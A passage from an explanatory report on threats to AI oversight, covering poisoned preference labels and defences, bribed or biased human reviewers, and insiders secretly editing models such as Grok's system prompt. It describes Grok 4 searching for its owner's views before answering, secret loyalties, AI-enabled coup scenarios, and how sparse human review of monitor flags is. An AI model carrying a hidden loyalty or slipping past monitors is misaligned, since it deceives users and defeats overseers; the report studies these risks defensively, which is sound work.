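| DPO with trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| DPO with both | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it removes. Against the attack aimed at a chosen model, it did worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons and also removed many honest ones. The penalty provided most of the protection against that attack, and adding trimming helped a little. The correction for random errors was the best method against random flips but by far the worst against the aimed attack, so a developer who mistakes deliberate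 flips for random errors can make the results much worse.

A 30% attack is also far larger than several of the attacks described earlier, which needed 5% of the labels or fewer. When Yang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in smaller samples from three datasets, the methods with the penalty ended up at least twice as far from the clean model as undefended DPO, and trimming alone brought no improvement. These were small models built on a fixed text encoder, and the experiment measured distance from the clean model, not harm. Still, the defence can leave a model further from the clean one than the attack alone would, and a developer rarely knows how many labels are false.

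*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers several AI systems that act in the same environment, such as autonomous vehicles. Each comparison carries a separate preference label for each system. An attacker may arbitrarily alter a share ε of the comparisons, where ε is less than one half. The aim is to find a set of strategies in which no system would gain much by changing its strategy alone.

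Their methods first estimate each system's objective while discounting suspicious data. They then choose the strategies that systems are estimated to gain least by departing from. If the data cover every relevant direction well, the guaranteed limit on that gain grows almost in proportion to ε. If the data cover only a stable set of strategies and each system's departures from it, the limit grows with √ε, so halving it requires cutting the corruption to a quarter. More data reduce the ordinary statistical error but not the error due to corruption.

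The first two methods need an impractical amount of computation. A third needs a manageable amount because it aims for a weaker kind of stability. Nika and colleagues leave implementation and experiments to future work. Their guarantees don't apply directly to a panel of raters, because the labels represent the preferences of systems in a game, and the attacker corrupts whole comparisons instead of recruiting people.

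### Paying for honest ratings

A developer can also try to give raters an incentive to be honest. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others. In the example with answers A and B, the first rater gained 0.25 by lying, but the second rater lost 0.5 as a result. Under VCG, the first rater would have to pay that 0.5 and would end up worse off than if they had told the truth.

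*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use VCG when a developer combines several groups' reward models, and *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends VCG to preference feedback on how to allocate resources. VCG suits organisations with a stake in the result better than crowdworkers, who rate for a wage and would probably not agree to pay for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and designed their method to work without them.

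Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree. This works when no correct answer is available, but it also rewards raters for guessing what most people will say. Under Bayesian truth serum, raters give both their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, which makes each question more work, and they earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

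*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons, using the fact that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Its tests used data on sushi preferences and music listening. In these schemes, raters do best by answering honestly as long as the other raters are honest too. The schemes don't help much if a briber pays more than the honest answer earns.

A simpler method is to pay a bonus to raters who do well on planted questions with known answers, which crowdwork platforms already use for vetting. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a contract, with a base wage and a single bonus. Raters who know the rules will cut their effort until they are only just likely enough to pass, so the gap between what the company gets and what it would get if it could see effort directly shrinks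 only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is now the number of planted questions. Going from 25 to 100 planted questions narrows the gap by a little under 60%. If raters' effort were fixed, the test's uncertainty would fall exponentially as n grew.

Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred planted questions, because raters can find ways around a smaller set. For someone who answers 500 questions, 50 planted ones would be a tenth of the paid work. Planted questions should look like ordinary ones and have nearly certain answers, since a wrong answer to a disputed question proves nothing. Liu and colleagues found such questions by using a reward model to pick the comparisons it predicted with the highest confidence. In most of the six datasets, the model's predictions for the top 10% by confidence matched the human labels more than 90% of the time.

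In an experiment with 90 raters, those who correctly answered every check question picked by a reward model were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed any. The difference was larger than with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". This shows that the questions help identify careful raters, but not that they make dishonest raters behave. As with ordinary vetting, a rater who lies only about disputed questions can still pass. If the reward model is corrupted, some of the "known" answers to the check questions may also be wrong.

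*Users as Annotators* (2025) says that neither contracts nor planted questions are feasible when raters are anonymous members of the public. It proposes using differences in quality between models to estimate how much weight to give each user's feedback.

### Honest minorities

A rater who gives −10 when everyone else gives about 1 may be lying, or may have noticed something the others missed. Suppose ten people rate how strongly a model should avoid jokes about disability. Seven mildly enjoy such jokes and rate it −0.1, while three find them deeply hurtful and rate it 1. The average is 0.23, so avoiding the jokes is better for the group, but the median is −0.1, so a model that followed the median would tell them.

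Adding raters in the same proportions would not help, because the median would stay at −0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues' second bound relies on the median approaching the average as raters join, which does not happen when preferences are this lopsided. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify the same pattern as the worst case for choosing raters at random: a small group with a strong preference and a large majority with a weak opposing one.

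They also looked for it in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. It did not generally arise, and random choice lost only a limited share of the possible welfare. But some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers were worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Some were also worse off under ordinary training and under a rule that maximised total welfare, so dropping strategyproofness would not have protected everyone.

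One remedy is to guarantee each person or group a minimum level of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. With this guarantee, nobody in their data fell below the minimum, but average welfare dropped further as the minimum rose. The extra weight also gives people an incentive to exaggerate harm, and the proofs of strategyproofness do not cover this rule.

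The objection is therefore right about the median, and switching to the mean would not answer it, because anyone can claim to feel strongly. A developer cannot tell a sincere outlier from a dishonest one by the ratings alone, and needs other evidence, such as the rater's reasons or the views of other people with the same experience.

### When the operator writes the instructions

All these methods compare raters with one another or with an answer key. Suppose the operator tells every rater to prefer answers that play down the risks of its products. Honest scores for frankness about those risks would have been 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the instruction lowers each by 2. The median falls from 1.0 to −1.0, but the raters agree as closely as before, so comparing them with one another doesn't reveal the bias.

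Trimming doesn't help either, because it works only when most labels are sound. Payments can make matters worse, because the operator writes the answers to the planted questions. A rater who ignores the instruction fails the test and loses the bonus, and peer prediction rewards the raters who comply.

The operator can get a similar result by choosing who rates instead of writing biased instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists selection through a platform's contracts as one way feedback can be skewed. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary training, each group's influence already depends on who is in the pool of raters. Their method makes such choices visible, but they acknowledge that the settings "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and leave open who should set them. To detect biased instructions, someone outside the operator's control would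 have to read them, or collect ratings of the same answers from people who had not seen the instructions.

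## Overseers who misuse the power to approve or block

A dishonest reviewer can do damage more directly than a dishonest rater, whose false choices affect a model only through training, where they are mixed with thousands of others. A reviewer who wrongly approves a loan, a diagnosis or a match to a suspect's face affects a real person immediately. Reviewers also know which case is in front of them, so they can review most cases honestly and cheat only in the few where someone has bribed them.

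### Human oversight as a target

Ditz and colleagues treat human oversight like a piece of software and look for ways to attack it, which security specialists call threat modelling. They first map who sends what to whom. Users send inputs to the AI system, receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseers. The AI system sends the overseers data about how it is running, and they respond with interventions such as a correction or a shutdown command. The overseers also feed this data into their own software, which helps them decide what to do. They report to a superior, who gives them instructions, and an external advisory board sends them guidelines.

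The diagram has five privilege boundaries, which are points where the right to act or intervene changes. They lie between users and the AI system, users and overseers, the AI system and overseers, overseers and their superior, and overseers and the advisory board. The superior has the highest privileges and can log in wherever the overseers can. The board has no powers inside the system, and no arrow in the diagram leads to it. It would therefore learn of a corrupt overseer or superior only if somebody went outside the normal channels to tell it.

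Ditz and colleagues then sort the threats into six standard types, from false identities to floods of traffic that knock a system offline. They place bribery and coercion under "repudiation", which covers forbidden operations that exploit a system's inability to track who did what. A bribed or threatened overseer can leak confidential information or alter data and functions. An overseer who can also edit the log can hide this afterwards, so some systems keep tamper-evident logs. Ditz and colleagues also observe that when an attacker uses an overseer's stolen login, the system records everything as the overseer's own work. A bribed overseer could therefore falsely claim that a thief had used their login.

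Their six countermeasures mostly protect against outsiders. Intrusion detection detects signs of a break-in, encryption protects data from eavesdroppers, and network management keeps the system running under heavy traffic. A bribed reviewer has a valid login, is entitled to read the data and needs the system to work. Intrusion detection might pick up someone who opens an unusual number of files, but not someone who approves a case already in their queue. Transparency, the fourth measure, means documenting the system's components, training data and development. That makes audits easier, but it reveals little about how the overseers behave.

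Ditz and colleagues mention bribery under only one measure, training. Staff learn to recognise improper influence and report threats, and the organisation provides a whistleblowing channel and requires people to disclose conflicts of interest. This could help a frightened reviewer who wants a way out, but a reviewer who has already taken a bribe will mainly learn what their colleagues are looking for. The disclosure rule is more useful, because a reviewer who hides a payment has broken it even if nobody can prove that any particular approval was wrong.

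The last measure is red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system using real attackers' methods. Taken literally, this would include offering reviewers a fake bribe. Ditz and colleagues don't propose fake bribes, but none of the six measures could otherwise identify a willing wrongdoer before a real briber does. The test would miss reviewers who would refuse a stranger's offer but accept a friend's.

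These measures would do little against a corrupt superior. The analysis covers attackers who pretend to be a superior, but not a real superior who gives corrupt instructions. Such a superior may also decide whether the organisation pays for a red team.

Ditz and colleagues come closer to this problem with the example of an eye clinic that uses AI to interpret retinal scans. The doctors use the AI's suggestions and are also responsible for overseeing it. A doctor who has made a mistake may neglect the oversight, because doing it properly would expose the mistake. They recommend several layers of oversight, with power divided between different parties. But in a small clinic, the doctors' medical and business superiors can be the same person, so there may be fewer layers than there appear to be.

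### Bribed reviewers at Amazon

A US prosecution shows how this kind of bribery works, although the staff involved dealt with sellers on a website, not the output of an AI system. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), six people, most of them consultants to independent sellers, had conspired since at least 2017 to pay more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. In return, the insiders allegedly reinstated products and accounts that Amazon had suspended, including dietary supplements that had prompted safety complaints and electronics flagged as flammable. The reinstated sellers and products then earned over $100 million in sales.

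The indictment alleges that insiders also suspended the accounts of rival sellers and passed on Amazon's confidential procedures, which show what a successful appeal looks like. Some allegedly approved baseless appeals that they had helped to write. One of the accused, Nishad Kunju, allegedly took bribes as a support worker in Hyderabad, then left, became a consultant and began paying his former colleagues.

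The court had sentenced all five U.S.-based defendants by September 2023, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). Three received prison terms of 10 to 20 months, and two received probation with home confinement. The judge told one defendant that he had stopped only because he was caught. Kunju remained a fugitive.

Sellers could bribe Amazon's insiders for much less than the insiders' decisions were worth to them. This will often be true of people who oversee AI too, since a reviewer on an ordinary salary may decide on loans or contracts worth many times that salary. Training will not change this, but an organisation can make each reviewer less valuable to a briber, for instance by assigning cases at random so that nobody can promise a particular result.

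### Reviewers with leanings of their own

Some reviewers already want a certain outcome and will favor it without being bribed. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They did not defer to an algorithm any more than to a human expert. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a person. This pattern did not appear in a later repeat with Dutch civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the participants more careful.

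*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, run by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with people who make such decisions for a living. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to return. The researchers used the results to train AI tools to predict who would do well as an employee or a borrower. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version did not have this information.

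Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair tool and a third had the generic tool. The researchers told those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so favouritism could cost them money.

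The professionals followed the two tools equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the tool. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans on average. The fair tool removed the bias in favour of women but not the bias over nationality. The generic tool turned the bias in favour of women into a bias against them, and its users also discriminated against Italians. They rejected much of the generic tool's advice but did not single out the discriminatory advice for rejection. In a later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

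The experiment also tested whether AI advice helps biased reviewers to discriminate. Both tools showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, so a biased reviewer could have started from the fair tool's grade and adjusted it to favor the applicants they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues had asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices, but no more with either tool than without AI. The professionals did override the fair tool to suit their own preferences, as the paper's conclusion stresses, but on these figures they would have followed those preferences to the same extent without it.

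This is somewhat reassuring about the racist admissions reviewer, whom we might expect to benefit from a clear explanation of the tool's ranking. However, the professionals had ordinary preferences and saw only 12 pairs each. Someone determined to abuse a tool might learn to use it more effectively over months of work with it.

The 13 professionals who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops saw their role as representing the company and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers are too few to generalise from, but if their attitude is common, a captured department can tell its reviewers what it wants without having to bribe them.

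### The two-person rule

An obvious response to an untrustworthy reviewer is to add a second one. The US armed forces' two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present, each of whom must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches is looser, because the two people check the match separately and neither has to watch the other.

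Suppose a harmful action needs approval from two reviewers, each with an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. The chance that both are corrupt is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is one-twentieth of the chance with a single reviewer.

Now suppose that both report to the same superior, and there is a 2% chance that this person is corrupt and can direct them both. The chance of a corrupt approval becomes

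0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.02245

or about 2.2%. The superior accounts for nearly nine tenths of the risk. With one reviewer under the same superior, the figure would be 6.9%, so the second reviewer still cuts the risk by two thirds, but that is a long way from the twentyfold improvement that independence promised.

Adding a third reviewer from the same department would lower the risk only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of a corrupt superior instead would lower it to 1.2%. Taking the second reviewer from another department with its own superior would lower it further. If that superior is equally likely to be corrupt, independently of the first, each reviewer has a 6.9% chance of going wrong, and the chance that both do is 0.5%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the true ones are, adding reviewers can't lower the risk below the chance that one person controls them all.

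Adding a second reviewer also adds a second person who can block. If either can refuse approval, and each also has a 5% chance of being willing to obstruct, the chance that at least one would obstruct is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Corrupt approval, independent reviewers | Corrupt approval, shared superior | Corrupt block, independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
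| One reviewer | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| Two, both must approve | 0.25% | 2.2% | 9.75% |
| Three, any two must approve | 0.73% | 2.7% | 0.73% |
| Three, all must approve | 0.01% | 2.0% | 14.3% |

Requiring any two of three reviewers to approve gives good protection against both wrong approvals and wrong blocks, but adds a salary. A department that can afford only two reviewers must decide which mistake is worse. With a facial recognition match, a wrong approval may put an innocent person in jail, while a wrong block may let an officer protect a guilty friend. One person should be able to stop a dangerous system, because requiring two would let a single corrupt overseer keep it running. Restarting it should require two people.

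The assumption of independence can fail even without a corrupt superior. In the Amazon case, one insider allegedly later recruited former colleagues. If either reviewer, when corrupt, has a 30% chance of recruiting an honest colleague, the chance that both end up corrupt rises from 0.25% to about 3.1%. An honest second reviewer may also approve a bad case that a corrupt colleague helped write, since someone who knows the procedures can make a baseless appeal look sound.

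Unlimited appeals weaken the rule further. If cases are assigned at random and 5% of a large staff is corrupt, a seller who has paid all the corrupt reviewers and appeals 20 times has a 64% chance of reaching at least one. If every appeal needs two reviewers, the chance of drawing a corrupt pair in 20 attempts is about 5%. Limiting the number of appeals, or sending repeat appeals to the reviewers who rejected the first one, would lower that chance further.

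### When more people make a system less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less secure.

The first is common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once or an added safeguard creates a new danger. For example, a guard hired to prevent theft may steal. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 10% with 10 guards and 39% with 50. Whether this applies to AI oversight depends on what one person can do alone. Adding reviewers makes a corrupt approval less likely if all of them must agree to it, but it can make a leak of applicants' personal data more likely, because each reviewer can leak the data without anyone's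 agreement.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking, where people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of harmful cases. Two who worked equally hard would together catch 96%, but if each relaxed and caught only 50%, together they would catch 75%. Each has to catch more than about 55% for the pair to do better than one diligent reviewer. Shirking also helps a corrupt reviewer, because a colleague who approves cases without checking them is almost as useful as an accomplice and doesn't have to be bribed.

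The third is overcompensation, where an organisation takes greater risks because it feels well protected. In the example with a shared superior, a second reviewer reduced the chance of a corrupt approval from 6.9% to 2.2%. If the department then felt safe enough to give the AI system more than about three times as many dangerous decisions, it would have more corrupt approvals than before.

Sagan's argument drew support and criticism in the journal that published it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that have no effect on one another. Bunn thought the point applied to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a task critical for safety or security, which would include the oversight of AI. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy as Sagan discussed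 it had little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended a risk-informed approach to terrorism. Such an approach chooses protections based on the ways an attack might happen, how likely each is and how much harm it would do.

The two positions are compatible for most practical purposes, because a second reviewer helps with some of the ways a reviewer could cause harm and not with others. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs in real organisations. For AI oversight, the most useful evidence would compare how many planted errors the same reviewers catch when they work alone and when they know a colleague will also check the case.

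### Building distrust into the rules

Adding reviewers is only one way to guard against dishonest ones. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes designing AI oversight, mainly in public bodies, around an idea from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and keep courts independent because they do not assume that officials will always be competent and honest, and this built-in distrust gives citizens better reason to trust the system as a whole.

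Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, whose judgement helps to produce a decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. A moderator who decides whether Facebook should remove a post is a first-degree overseer. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals and in 2022 restored a removed cartoon about the Colombian police, is a second-degree one. Overseers of either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives, and he offers six principles to deal with these problems.

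The example of the university that ranks applicants with an AI tool can test each principle. In one version, a parent bribes a reviewer to approve their child's application. In the other, the reviewers are honest, but the university's fundraisers have captured the admissions department, which wants donors' children to get in.

**Justification** means an institution should explain why it uses an AI system and have evidence that its oversight works. Laux suggests testing incentives as well as competence. The bribed reviewer would probably pass such a test, since they judge ordinary applications well. The captured department would write its own justification, but if it had to state publicly that donors' children get no special treatment, a journalist or a court would have a claim to check.

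**Periodical mandates** are fixed terms of office. Laux applies them only to second-degree overseers, such as auditors who might be lenient with a client in order to be rehired. The university could also rotate its reviewers, so the parent would have to start again with someone new. Rotation would not constrain a department that picks the replacements, and Laux acknowledges that rotation can keep people from building expertise.

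**Collective decisions** include the two-person rule. Laux notes that a draft of the AI Act gave no reason why biometric matches should need two people. He reads the rule as a possible defence against bad incentives. If the aim were better judgement, he would add a third person, because two are almost always too few for their errors to cancel out. A second reviewer makes the parent's task much harder, but a department that gives both reviewers the same instructions acts as the shared superior in the earlier calculation.

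**Limited competence of institutions** means that no single body should have the power to make a decision, judge the complaints about it and expand its own remit. An appeals body outside the university would be an obstacle to the captured department, because the fundraisers have no authority over that body. It would help less against the bribed reviewer, because whoever paid for the approval would not appeal, and the applicant who lost the place does not know why.

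The appeals body would therefore need the right to open cases that nobody has complained about. If it examined a random 5% of approvals, a reviewer who sold one approval would have a 5% chance of having at least one checked, rising to 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The examiner would still have to recognise that the approval was wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing cases where people override an AI system, to look for bias. The sample should also include cases where the reviewer left the ranking alone, because a briber can gain just as much when a faulty ranking stands.

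**Justiciability and accountability** give people the right to complain or go to court, and could make overseers liable when they fail on purpose or through negligence. The threat of a lawsuit might deter the bribed reviewer if someone is likely to find out. A court can order even a captured department to hand over its internal instructions. But if overseers are personally liable, the department could let an honest reviewer take the blame for following orders. Laux notes that people can use these rights only if they receive an explanation of how the oversight worked.

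**Transparency** means publishing how oversight is organised and how well the overseers perform. Figures for each reviewer might reveal one who approves far too many applications, but not one who sells two places a year. Openness can also help cheats. Sellers gained an unfair advantage from access to Amazon's confidential procedures, and an institution that published every detail of its checks would give cheats the same help for free. The captured department would choose what to publish, and would probably leave out its instructions about donors.

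Laux expects all six principles to improve the incentives of the overseers they apply to, though the effects may differ between AI systems. In the university example, the effects depend mainly on who applies the principle. The department can satisfy most of the six on paper while still favouring donors, but not when a court or an outside appeals body applies them.

Outside bodies need enough technical knowledge to disagree with the people they check. Laux therefore suggests having several bodies with comparable expertise that could check one another, and thinks competition between oversight providers might work. That would depend on who chooses the provider, because the most lenient one would have an advantage if the department could pick its own overseer.

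## Insiders who alter a model in secret

Someone with access to a model can change its behaviour for every user at once, whereas a reviewer can only judge what it produces. The best-documented cases involve the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Editing it takes minutes and can be done without retraining the model, so it is probably the easiest way for an insider to change how a model behaves.

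### The edits to Grok's instructions

In early 2025, Grok was naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, but its answers then softened. xAI admitted that a February change to the system prompt had shielded the two men, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company called it unauthorised, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and reversed the change.

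At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Users who asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog got a lecture on "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly amplified. Users and journalists brought the change to light. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person got such access or why the change initially went unnoticed.

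A day later, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly contained an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives". But the source for that wording was Grok itself, and xAI did not say whether the two events were connected.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did publish the prompts. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no such openness at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

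When Grok produced antisemitic answers that July, xAI blamed prompt text that included an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison found that this text was missing from the published prompt history, which xAI updated by hand. So within two months xAI had kept its first promise only in part. The other two promises concern the company's internal work, so nobody can check them by reading prompts.

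Published prompts also don't show changes made to a model in other ways. Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI removed the February edit. Tests in April gave the same result, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment of the model's output. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about such methods.

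A more basic limit of review is that it protects the company's control over its model, not the users. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in July that xAI itself had changed the prompt so that Grok would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. An insider might have wanted the same change, but the company approved this one.

### A model that looked up its owner's opinions

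xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's stance on an issue before giving its own. Willison reproduced the behaviour and thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it. xAI agreed, in a statement that Willison also recorded. When a user asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had made it, and so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to stop this.

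xAI's admissions establish that somebody changed the prompt in February and May, and independent tests establish that Grok 4 consulted Musk's views. The claim that someone bypassed the review in May rests on xAI's word. None of these reports identifies that person or shows that Musk or another leader gave the order. The edits did suit Musk's public positions, which is why The Decoder was suspicious, but an employee trying to please him would have left the same traces. xAI could also have issued the same statement if the order had come from the top. An outsider would need records from inside the company to tell these possibilities apart.

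### Why suspicion falls on senior staff

The edits of 2025 were too crude to stay hidden. Researchers worry more about secret loyalties. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secret loyalty by its effect: the model's outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests, and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors or users. The beneficiary could be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. Grok 4's searches come close to meeting this definition, although xAI says nobody planned them.

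In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to benefit from a model's secret loyalty. They concede that instilling a sophisticated loyalty would currently take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. But as companies automate AI research, an executive could have AI systems do the work with few people watching. One loyal generation of models could then help make the next one loyal, and such models could eventually be used in governments and armed forces.

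Senior staff may also have permissions that others lack, or be able to demand them. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain that ordinary controls restrain executives less because executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that are supposed to catch them. An executive may also be the person who approves the exceptions that an engineer would have to request.

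Banerjee and Aarne, however, consider foreign states the most likely attackers, rather than executives. They rate insiders only "moderately likely", though a state may recruit an insider. They add that junior researchers have hands-on access to training and attract less attention than an executive would. Neither ranking is based on a record of real cases, so the disagreement is about who has the best opportunity.

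Recent figures support Davidson et al.'s point about disappearing colleagues. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records. Senior staff still decide whether to release a model or scale up an experiment.

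The people who might notice a strange instruction are therefore leaving the process sooner than the people with the authority to give one. The monitors might still flag such an instruction from an executive, but that depends largely on who configures the monitors, and an executive could still go unseen depending on who receives their warnings.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

The position paper calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives defenders something definite to look for. Banerjee argues at greater length that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals in training without anyone intending it.

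One of his reasons is that the list of plausible beneficiaries is short. He estimates about 25 high-priority names, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with enough access. An auditor can test whether a model treats each of them differently from comparable people. If the test wrongly flags 1% of innocent names, a list of 25 will produce a false alarm about one time in four, and a list of 2,000 about 20 false alarms. Either number is small enough to investigate. A loyalty that appears only in circumstances the auditor didn't think to try is a harder problem.

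Banerjee also expects attackers to use AI systems to do the technical work, so a human has to tell those systems what to do. Defenders could then concentrate on what people write to AI systems instead of following everything the systems do, which is attractive given the volumes that Pistillo and colleagues report. But somebody has to read the executives' messages too, and an executive who controls the logs could exempt their own account on grounds of confidentiality.

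If only one company's model is compromised, models from other companies can check its work. This defence fails if one actor compromises all the companies, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can follow what its model does. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, so by his forecast the defence may not last.

He also argues that a defender who catches an attacker once can stop them from trying again, because a company can dismiss a researcher and prosecutors can charge one. Accidental misalignment, however, can return in the next training run. He is most tentative in suggesting that defenders with similar resources could study the attackers' methods and learn what traces they leave, which he calls possible rather than likely.

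The comparison with misalignment is fairly convincing when the attacker is a junior employee. The company can dismiss the attacker and has more staff, computing power and information. When the attacker runs the company, the attacker has most of those advantages. The head of security reports to the attacker, and only someone else with authority over the company can dismiss them.

The position paper draws too sharp a line when it says that governance can deal with open loyalties while secret ones require technical solutions. Auditors need access to the model, and if the suspect decides whether they get it, better technical tools will not help much.

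### Protecting the weights and the data

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four layers of defence, all of which they consider underdeveloped. The first, infrastructure security, is meant to prevent tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data and the filters that clean that data.

Detecting secret changes to a model relies heavily on hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with modern functions nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

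A company can record the fingerprint of a finished model and regularly compare it with the fingerprint of the model on its servers. If the two differ, someone has swapped or altered the weights. The same check works for a system prompt. A server that accepted only prompts with an approved fingerprint would have rejected the edit of 14 May, unless whoever made it could also edit the list of approved fingerprints.

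During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. The company could save the model's state at every step, along with the data used, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. It could also make training exactly repeatable, so an auditor could rerun part of it and check whether the result matched. Banerjee and Aarne say both ideas need more research.

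Several people should have to authorise a model before it goes into use, and someone independent should confirm that the model on the servers is the one they authorised. Like the two-person rule for reviewers, this does little if all the approvers report to the same executive.

For the data, they recommend storage where files can't be changed once written, copies in different places, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and a record of every filter the company applies. To protect the filters, the company can plant samples it knows are bad. If one gets through, someone may have weakened the filter.

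Dividing the work also helps, since an engineer who knows only one filter cannot easily design data that passes them all. But it slows the work and gives more power to the few people who know the whole system. Davidson and colleagues would divide model development in the same way, with different teams writing the rules for the model's behaviour, turning them into training data and running the training. They would also have several people review all the code, though they acknowledge that two of them could conspire.

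### A log that the leadership cannot rewrite

Most of these measures produce records, and an insider with enough access can falsify records. Chained hashes make this detectable. Each new entry in the log gets a fingerprint that covers both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

H is the hash function and h(n) is the fingerprint after entry n. The example uses invented four-character fingerprints, but real ones are much longer.

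| Entry | What the fingerprint covers | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
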